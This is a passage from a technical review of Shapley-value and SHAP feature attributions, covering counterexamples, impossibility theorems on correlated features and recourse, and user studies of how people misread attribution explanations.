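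*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows the opposite error, in which a relevant feature gets no credit. Its classifier outputs the value of feature 2 when feature 1 is on, and the value of feature 3 when feature 1 is off. If all three are on, the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is relevant because it belongs to one of these sets. Learning that it is on raises the average output by 1/4 if only feature 2 is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only feature 3 is known, and otherwise has no effect. The two changes have equal weight and cancel, so feature 1's Shapley value is zero.

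### How often the rankings conflict

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every classifier with four on/off features and two classes, apart from the two that always give the same answer. This made 65,534 classifiers and 1,048,544 predictions:

| Conflict | Classifiers with at least one case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets some credit | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
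| The same, and both have the same sign | 11.65% | 11,776 |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The percentages overstate how often a typical user would see a misleading ranking, because a classifier counts even if the ranking misleads on only one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of predictions and ranks first, as in the worked example, in 0.16%.

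Most of these classifiers are arbitrary tables that nobody would train. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also tested decision trees trained on six public datasets with on/off features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 995 of the 3,200 inputs (31%), and the share ranged from 3.1% to 59.4% across the datasets. On one dataset, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant for a quarter of the inputs. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of exactly zero. Misleading rankings therefore also occur in trained classifiers, but these trees had at most ten features, and the experiment treated all inputs as equally likely.

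Each conflict has been proven to occur in larger classifiers, but there are no figures for how often. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show how to build examples of each conflict with arbitrarily many features. They also give lower bounds on the number of such classifiers, but call these bounds fairly loose. With four features, the bound guarantees at least one classifier in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, whereas the full count is 40,448. As the number of features grows, the guaranteed share of all classifiers shrinks towards zero. The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the public reviews.

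### Class codes and smooth models

Some of the group's examples have more than two classes and average the class labels as if they were quantities. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledge in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that such examples can seem artificial. Their smallest example has two features, both on in the input being explained. If feature 1 is on, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is off, the output is 3 when feature 2 is on and −5 when feature 2 is off. Feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet it gets a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 gets 1.

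If −5, 3 and 1 are only codes for three classes, other codes should do just as well. They give different results:

| Code, both features off | Code, only feature 2 on | Code, feature 1 on | Value of feature 1 | Value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row scores the predicted class as 1 and every other class as 0. This is closest to normal practice, in which SHAP explains the score of one class, and here SHAP agrees with relevance on both features. The example is therefore weak evidence against SHAP for classifiers with more than two classes. The two-class examples do not have this problem, because changing the two class codes only shifts and rescales the average, which leaves the ranking of features by attribution size unchanged.

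It also does not affect models whose outputs are real quantities. Suppose the outputs −5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for some class. Feature 1 still gets 0, while feature 2 gets 0.05. For such models, Létoffé and colleagues have to choose how small a change in the output counts as no change. Feature 2 is irrelevant if this tolerance is below 0.1. It becomes relevant at 0.1, because holding it on is then also sufficient to keep the output within the tolerance, at 0.6 or 0.7. In both cases, the attribution of 0 to feature 1 is a problem.

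Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output can change only so fast as the input changes. They also sketch an argument for models with any desired number of derivatives. Sudden jumps in the output are therefore not the cause. However, the researchers designed the functions to produce the conflict, so the results show that it can occur in smooth models but don't show that it is common.

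### The corrected scores

The group does not want to abandon Shapley values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep the formula and replace the average output with a new value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. Political scientists have used the same idea since 1954 to measure voters' power, crediting a voter when their support turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

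The table compares the two kinds of score for the two worked examples and for the patient with fever, cough and sneezing:

| Example | Features | Ordinary Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, all off | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Three features, all on | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 |
| Patient, flu probability | Fever, cough, sneezing | 0.437, 0.168, −0.335 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

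According to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the new function ensures that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also do not depend on the codes used for the classes, so the classes need not be numbers.

The drawback is that checking sufficiency can take a lot of computation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had warned that any measure that respected relevance would probably be hard to compute, even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. When the model is complex, the group's software, nuSHAP, therefore checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs, and a set of features passes if no sampled input contradicts it. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the results as accurate to the data but not to the model. With many features and few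 samples, a small set can pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

Agreement between the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP varied widely across 11 datasets. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places, the average was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.37 for census data, 0.05 for insurance customers and 0.00 for handwritten digits. The digits have 784 pixels, and nuSHAP determined sufficiency from about 2,900 samples, so sparse data could account for part of the disagreement there. Sparse data can't explain the overlaps of 0.70 and 0.53 on two datasets with only 64 possible inputs, because the sample included nearly all of those inputs.

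Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of their tests, but they define "misleading" as disagreement with relevance. A low overlap between SHAP and relevance shows only that the two scores measure different things. It counts against SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

### Whether irrelevant means unimportant

The patient's fever and cough together guarantee a prediction of flu, with or without sneezing. Neither is enough alone. Without the cough, flu and cold tie at 42.2%, and without the fever, the model predicts a cold. Sneezing is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is twice the size of cough's, so the Shapley ranking is misleading by the group's criterion.

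Yet the corrected scores leave out sneezing, as the attribution for the flu logit did, even though sneezing is why the model gives flu a probability of 60% and not 92%. They leave out any feature value that can only count against the predicted class. If a set containing such a value guarantees the prediction, the set still guarantees it without that value, so the value never belongs to a minimal set. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they cannot show evidence for a competing class. They would be the same if the model gave flu a probability of 99%, as long as the same sets were sufficient.

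Relevance is instead suited to identifying which facts settle the decision. In the four-feature example, changing feature 1 alone leaves the class unchanged, whereas changing any one of the others reverses it. Someone who used the Shapley ranking to decide what to change would start with the one feature that does not change the class on its own. Even for identifying the deciding facts, the definition of relevance has a weakness, because "every possible input" includes combinations that never occur in reality. The use of such inputs is also the main objection to marginal removal.

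Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that acknowledges the reported limitations but cites the method's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. The defence does not answer the counterexamples, but the call for reassessment is convincing mainly for studies that treated a high Shapley value as a sign that a feature determines the prediction.

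### Correlated features and equally good models

When features are correlated, a ranking can mislead even if every attribution is right about its own model. At the clinic described earlier, cough and sneezing always occur together, so a second classifier could replace 2 × cough with 2 × sneezing in the flu logit and give every patient there the same probabilities as the first. The clinic's data therefore provide no reason to prefer either classifier. With marginal removal, however, attributions for the flu logit would rank cough above sneezing in the first classifier and below it in the second.

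Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method of ranking can avoid the resulting conflict. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking reflects the model.
- **Stable:** the ranking survives retraining.
- **Complete:** the method ranks all the features, so it cannot report a tie.

This use of "complete" is unrelated to sums or competing classes. The rankings are also global, meaning they order features by importance over a whole dataset, for example by average absolute SHAP value, rather than for one prediction.

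The four-line proof assumes that training can produce two models of similar quality that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, an assumption called the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. That order is the reverse of one model's order, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Earlier impossibility theorems, including that of Bilodeau and colleagues, do not cover retraining.

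Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, most of them short, and the work exposed two inconsistencies in the original assumptions. The central theorem requires only the Rashomon property, but how often real models have that property has to be measured. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings, and Caraker and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

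Further results estimate how lopsided the credit can become, using stronger assumptions about training. In boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to choose gets more credit than an equally informative partner, by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 5. For the Lasso it is infinite, while in random forests the imbalance fades as the number of trees grows.

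There are two ways to resolve this conflict, and each gives up one of the properties. One is to explain a single model and accept that retraining may reverse the order of features, up to half the time for interchangeable ones. The other is to train many models and average their SHAP values, which Caraker and colleagues call DASH. With at least 25 models, reversals fall below 1%, but DASH reports interchangeable features as tied. Conditional removal does not resolve the conflict when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

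In an example from Caraker and colleagues, a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining on the same data can change which of the two appears as the main reason for a refusal. Caraker and colleagues say this is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes correct Shapley values for each model. Averaging the attributions over 25 models would remove the instability, but a tie between the two features would not show a refused applicant which one the lender's actual model had relied on. The applicant needs the attribution for that model, even if the next version would give another reason. A researcher who wants to know which measure predicts default better should prefer the tie, because the data do not settle the question.

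## What an attribution does not say about changing the input

If income has a positive attribution in a loan decision, the applicant cannot conclude that earning more would raise the score further. Nor does an attribution of zero mean that a feature could change without affecting the decision. Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers that made a more precise version of this mistake, claiming that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.

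The patient's attributions happen to support this kind of reading. A symptom can only be changed by removing it, which returns it to its baseline value, and removing any one symptom changes the flu probability by about its Shapley value. Income, however, can move up or down by any amount. With marginal removal, its Shapley value compares the applicant's income with other people's incomes, but the applicant wants to know the effect of a slightly higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, the comparison may not help answer that question at all.

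### The user as a hypothesis tester

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as choosing between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when a feature stays within a distance δ of its value in a given input. In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the score stays constant or varies noticeably as the feature changes, for example to find out whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

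The user sees only the attribution and applies a rule to it, such as rejecting the null hypothesis of a constant score whenever the attribution exceeds 0.1. The rule may be randomized. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Both are worst-case probabilities over all the models the user considers possible.

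A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which add up to 1. Any other rate of random rejection gives the same sum, so a rule is better than guessing only if its sum is higher than 1.

The theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: this is sum completeness, with the average score over the baseline data, E[f(X)], in place of a single baseline score.
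- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n), then feature j's attribution is the one it would get for f_j alone.

Marginal Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients when averaged over the baseline data. The theorem also assumes that the baseline data include feature values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Neural networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can represent such functions. Under these assumptions, every rule based on the attribution satisfies

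specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No such rule is therefore guaranteed to beat random guessing.

### The same attribution with different slopes

With a single feature, completeness fixes the whole attribution, which is the model's score minus its average score. Following an illustration in the paper, suppose the feature equals 0.1 and the baseline data are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each function below is zero when the feature is zero, and its slope can change only at 0.2:

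| Slope up to 0.2 | Slope above 0.2 | Score at 0.1 | Average score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −1 | −2.25 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.625 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Three of the five functions have a Shapley value of 0.1, but near the input one rises, one falls and one is flat. Three of the five are identical up to 0.2, with a slope of 1, yet their Shapley values are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The last function rises everywhere, so increasing the feature would raise the score, but its Shapley value is negative because the input's score is below average. Integrated Gradients gives the same five values, because the total is the same and there is only one feature to assign it to.

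The proof generalizes this construction. It starts with any function, leaves it unchanged inside the neighbourhood, and adds a function b outside it. The score at the input stays the same, but the average score changes by E[b(X)], so the attribution changes by −E[b(X)]. Changing the size and sign of b can produce any attribution. Therefore, for every attribution value, one model with that value satisfies the starting hypothesis and another violates it.

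Suppose the user's rule rejects with probability q on seeing that value. It wrongly rejects for the first model with probability q, so its worst-case specificity is at most 1 − q. It correctly rejects for the second model with the same probability, so its worst-case sensitivity is at most q. Their sum is therefore at most 1. With several features, we can use linearity to construct a model as a sum of one-feature functions and repeat the argument for the feature in question.

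*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about complex models with many linear pieces. It contrasts this with its own result that attributions fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, which it addresses by assigning credit to groups of features. But the functions in the table have at most two pieces each, so the theorem's examples can be simple too.

The gradient distinguishes every slope in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can succeed at tasks where SHAP and Integrated Gradients may fail. The theorem does not cover gradients or LIME because neither has sum completeness. A gradient can still mislead if the model's slope changes within the neighbourhood, and LIME's coefficients can mislead if the kernel is wide.

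### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem does not rule out that failures are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

Quadratic functions show how this happens. Let the score be a·t + b·t², where t is the feature and a and b are independent random numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero. With the baseline used above and an input of 0.1, the two quantities are

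slope = a + 0.2b

Shapley value = 0.1a − 0.323b

The slope depends mostly on a and the Shapley value mostly on b, so their signs disagree 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. At an input of 0.9, they disagree only 18% of the time. For these functions, the sign of the Shapley value predicts the sign of the slope better when the input is near the edge of the data than when it is typical.

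Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and examined 20 examples. They evaluated the networks directly to see whether the output rose, fell or stayed flat as a feature changed, and checked how well attributions predicted the answer. Varying the threshold at which the user rejects the starting hypothesis gives a curve of sensitivity against specificity.

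SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, for example in Bilodeau and colleagues' recourse task on wine-quality data and their spurious-feature task on CIFAR-10. Accuracy sometimes exceeded 50%, but only because one answer was more common than the other. If a network's output rises with a feature in 70% of cases, always answering "rises" will be right 70% of the time without using the attribution. These results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as a product of contrived functions, although they cover only two questions about neural networks.

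### Zero for every real input

An attribution of zero at one input is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter, as the table shows. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can depend even on a feature whose SHAP value is exactly zero throughout the data. Scientists often discard the features with the lowest average absolute SHAP values over a dataset, so they could discard a feature that the model depends on.

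Their example is a function on a ring of points, but two features of a clinic's patients are enough. Suppose a quarter of the patients are children, a quarter are adults under 65 and half are pensioners. All the pensioners take a certain medicine, and nobody else does. A model gives these scores:

| | Child | Adult under 65 | Pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medicine | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 3 | −3 | 0 |

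For patients who take no medicine, changing the age group can change the score from −1 to 1. Yet the marginal Shapley value of age group is zero for every patient at the clinic. For a child, adding age group before medicine use raises the average score from 0 to 1, because the explainer pairs the child's age group with medicine use drawn from the whole clinic. Adding it after medicine use lowers the average from 0 to −1. These two contributions cancel, as they do for adults under 65, and both are zero for pensioners.

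The model's dependence on age appears in combinations that never occur, such as a child who takes the medicine. For that child, age group has a Shapley value of 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if its Shapley value is zero for all such combinations as well as for the real patients. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. A small average on the shuffled data then guarantees that the feature has little effect on the predictions. This guarantee holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the true Shapley values poorly.

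### Models simple enough to read

Linear models escape the impossibility theorem because the user knows too much about their shape for distant behaviour to vary independently. With marginal removal, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = w_j × (x_j − average of feature j)

Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average gives the slope w_j exactly, unless that difference is zero. The attribution's sign alone doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score. In a linear model where higher income raises the score, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative attribution for income, even though earning more would raise their score.

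Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* how simple a model has to be in general for an explanation to be informative. In their setup, a user knows the model's prediction for one applicant and tries to work out its decisions for a random group of others. The prediction alone leaves many patterns of decisions possible. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the choice of the group, it rules out at least one of these patterns.

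Common methods fail even this modest requirement when the user knows little about the model. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small, so they have no general advantage over SHAP. Any finite number of explanations can also leave the user no better informed. These results are in tension with the usual reason for computing attributions, which is that the model is too complex to understand directly. They also depend on what the user knows, so a developer who can guarantee a limit on the model's complexity can make the same attribution informative.

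In tabular data, interactions between features are a common reason that attributions don't show how changing an input would change the prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses SHAP with a model of heart disease and sees a plot in which many patients' SHAP values for age rise with age. In one of the paper's examples, the values rose in this way among similar patients, but increasing the current patient's age with everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could therefore wrongly conclude from the plot that the model would give this patient a higher risk if the patient were older.

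A made-up model with two features shows where the missing effect goes. Suppose the risk score rises by 7 for each decade above the average age in people with angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart), and falls by 1 per decade in people without it. Half the population has angina, regardless of age. For someone without angina who is u decades older than average, the calculation is:

| Feature | Contribution when added first | Contribution when added second | Shapley value |
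|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3u | −u | u |
| No angina | 0 | −4u | −2u |
| Sum | | | −u |

Each extra decade raises the Shapley value for age by 1 but lowers this person's score by 1. The plot for age does not show the drop in score because that drop appears in the Shapley value for angina, which also depends on age.

This cannot happen in an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions. Each Shapley value then depends only on its own feature, and the plot shows exactly how the score changes with that feature. Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly so in a small region. Günther and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that can be used to check this. If the SHAP values for each of d features have a variance of at most ε among inputs that share the same value of that feature, then an additive model fits the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most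 d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1.

The impossibility theorem also does not apply to the question attributions were built to answer: how the score at the input differs from the baseline score. In the one-feature table, the sign of the Shapley value always correctly shows whether the input scores above or below average. Bilodeau and colleagues leave Shapley values with conditional removal to future work.

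### Querying the model directly

Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the user has settled on a specific question. To test for a spurious feature, the user tries n values of the feature within the neighbourhood and concludes that the model uses it if any output differs. A constant model never produces a difference, so the specificity is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sensitivity can reach

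1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the scale of variation that the user wants to detect, L is an upper limit on the model's slope and δ is the radius of the neighbourhood. If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, then 44 evaluations give a sensitivity of 99%. A model that could be 100 times as steep would need about 4,600, because it could hide its variation in a much narrower range. For a trained network, L may be large or unknown, which weakens the guarantee.

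Direct querying can require many model evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features, four times LIME's default for tables, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Questions about joint changes require the most evaluations, since a grid with ten values for each of ten features has ten billion points. An applicant who asks only about income needs far fewer, but someone has to know which question to ask. An attribution covers every feature and can suggest which ones to query, though a feature with an attribution near zero may also be worth querying.

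The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues (2026) propose combine the two approaches. A card for the doctor shows the usual SHAP plot for age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The software also varies the age of each of these patients, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as an envelope around the plot. If the envelope is narrow, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age. A wide envelope, as in the example where the predicted risk fell, is a warning against that reading. The model's provider has to do the extra work, and the doctor doesn't need to know about additivity.

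Another response is to build the task into the attribution method. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a language model's internal components by learning which ones the model can do without. The user chooses a loss function that defines good performance, and training adjusts the ranking to minimise it. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply, because their method produces a ranking whose scores need not add up to any particular total, and because it optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had suggested. After one training step, the scores are equivalent on average to a form of Integrated Gradients, so any improvement comes from further training. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is good evidence for optimising the task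 of interest, but the benchmark did not test whether the scores predict the effect of small changes to a classifier's input.

Even a correct answer about the model's input may not help an applicant decide what to do. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in an account and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save the money over two years. By then the applicant will be 34, perhaps with a higher income, and those changes may also affect the model's decision.

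## What users conclude from attributions

Proofs can establish which conclusions an attribution supports, but only experiments with people can show what readers conclude from it and whether a more faithful or more complete explanation improves those conclusions.

### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2013. Their recommender chose artists by comparing each participant with about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm, then chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people with no background in computer science had explanations on paper and listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, they said why they thought the system had picked it.

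Completeness here has the broad sense of how much of the system an explanation describes. The most complete version showed the song features available to the system, all 15 listeners it had matched with the participant, its confidence in each song and a flow chart of the process. The least complete version showed only five of those listeners and left out the confidence and the flow chart. To vary soundness, the researchers described either the real ensemble, a single tree trained to imitate it, or an even cruder tree with only one feature.

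Each participant received explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness. The researchers scored participants' mental models of how the system worked by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were highly sound and highly complete. Some of the lowest came from the group whose explanations were highly sound but had low completeness. Participants who received highly complete explanations also made more mentions per person of features the system used (5.5, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer of features it did not use (4.6 against 6.3).

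Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for people's mental models. Soundness still affected trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who had seen the one-feature tree. One of them could not understand why the tree kept using loudness.

With four or five people in each group, these comparisons are only suggestive. No group had explanations that were low on both properties, and the more complete explanations differed from the others in several ways at once. However, all 17 participants at some point credited the system with information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although every group had a sheet listing all the features the system used.

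### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people read too much into an explanation. Their 200 online participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases:

- a ranking of the features by importance
- a chart of how the prediction changes with two of the features
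- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, either a logistic regression or a decision tree

The importance ranking described the whole model, so unlike the output of LIME or SHAP, it was not an attribution for a single prediction. The models were simple enough to read directly, so all the explanations were exactly faithful, and any mistakes came from how people interpreted them.

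For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the importance ranking showed which measurement the model relied on most, but not whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, they did best with the counterfactual, but were still correct only 39% of the time. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times. Those who did well on the first kind of statement did not do significantly better on the second. With the importance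 ranking, participants who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who saw that they could not.

The researchers conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most likely to mislead. The ranking and the chart fit this pattern when compared with the counterfactual. The model itself fits less well. It was the hardest explanation to understand, yet people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the ranking or the chart. The statements used in the study also differed for each kind of explanation, which may account for some of the differences in results.

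Lay users can be overconfident about Shapley values too. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people a table of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. Red or blue shading in each cell showed how far that value raised or lowered the risk. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online. They rated their own understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

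| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

At first, the explanations made the online participants feel they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanation. On eight prediction questions, the online participants averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group averaged 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

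Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest why the test was hard. Some inferred general rules from a few features, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, and missed the effect of another feature. Some assumed that a feature such as the number of dependants must always push the risk in the same direction, and judged the model illogical when it did not.

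Chromik and colleagues interpret the falling ratings as an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their understanding of complicated things until they have to use or explain it. The online ratings hardly changed until participants saw their results, so writing a description was not enough to correct them. Everyone who took the prediction test had already seen explanations, so the study does not show how much the Shapley values had taught people.

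Interviews show in more detail how such mistakes arise. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an imaginary application for a higher credit limit. Each person saw a SHAP explanation, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the applicant's score would change as each feature changed. All nine could use the SHAP values to rank the features and see which ones had lowered the score.

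Four of the nine also took the sign of a contribution as advice on which way to change the feature. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so the applicant should raise them. This might be right for income, but a large debt can contribute negatively, and more debt would make the score worse. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, a Shapley value may give no reliable information about the direction of a feature's effect.

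The other explanations led to similar mistakes. Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important for the original score, and all nine tried to judge importance from the curves. Participants made assumptions about how an explanation worked and derived answers from them, and rarely concluded that a question could not be answered from the explanation.

Legal experts can also struggle to use these explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP. They collected questionnaires from nine experts and held six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on whether an explanation complied with EU data protection law depended closely on whether it would help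 people exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether more faithful explanations give people a better understanding. The study had 200 participants and set the correctness of the explanations at four exact levels.

The task was to predict how an AI would classify curves of 200 time points. Each curve combined random ups and downs with one added feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The added feature covered 30 points at a random position. The random part contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly pick out the added one without help.

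That help was a heatmap that highlighted part of the curve. In the fully correct version, the highlight matched the position of the added feature. In the other versions, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature. They didn't use a real classifier or attribution method, because then they could only have estimated how correct the highlight was.

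Each participant saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's class for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 more without it, and afterwards described the pattern they thought the AI used. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
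|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive. The estimated drop in accuracy was 6.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers found no significant drop between 70% and 55% correctness and could rule out one of 10 points or more.

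The averages don't show the split between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who could do the task at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

People who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that some had learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule, or could not put what they knew into words. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it, so they may not have understood what the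 highlighting was for.

People judged their own understanding poorly. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with less correct heatmaps, 40% still agreed at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although these groups' predictions were little better than guesses. Self-ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. Users may therefore tell a developer that an explanation helped them when it did not.

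The experiment suggests that not every improvement in a faithfulness score benefits users. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no detectable difference in this task, and many people were still guessing when correctness was perfect. These percentages do not apply to LIME or SHAP, whose errors can scatter credit across an image instead of moving one highlight slightly to the side. Real attributions can also have the wrong sign, whereas the heatmaps in this experiment had no signs.

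Every group in the experiment had a heatmap, so the poor results at 55% could mean either that a misplaced highlight carries no usable information or that it draws attention away from the right part of the curve. A group without heatmaps would have helped separate these possibilities.

Baer and colleagues also review earlier studies that compared real attribution methods on images. These studies found no clear link between correctness scores and people's performance, but either of two problems could have hidden a real link. People could recognise the object for themselves in some of the tasks, and the methods' heatmaps differed in appearance as well as in correctness.

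### Adding up the bars

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) investigated how people use attributions to predict a model's output. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting whether a model that used five features would rate wines as high or low quality. Some explanations showed signed attributions. Others set the negative values to zero, which the researchers call feature importance.

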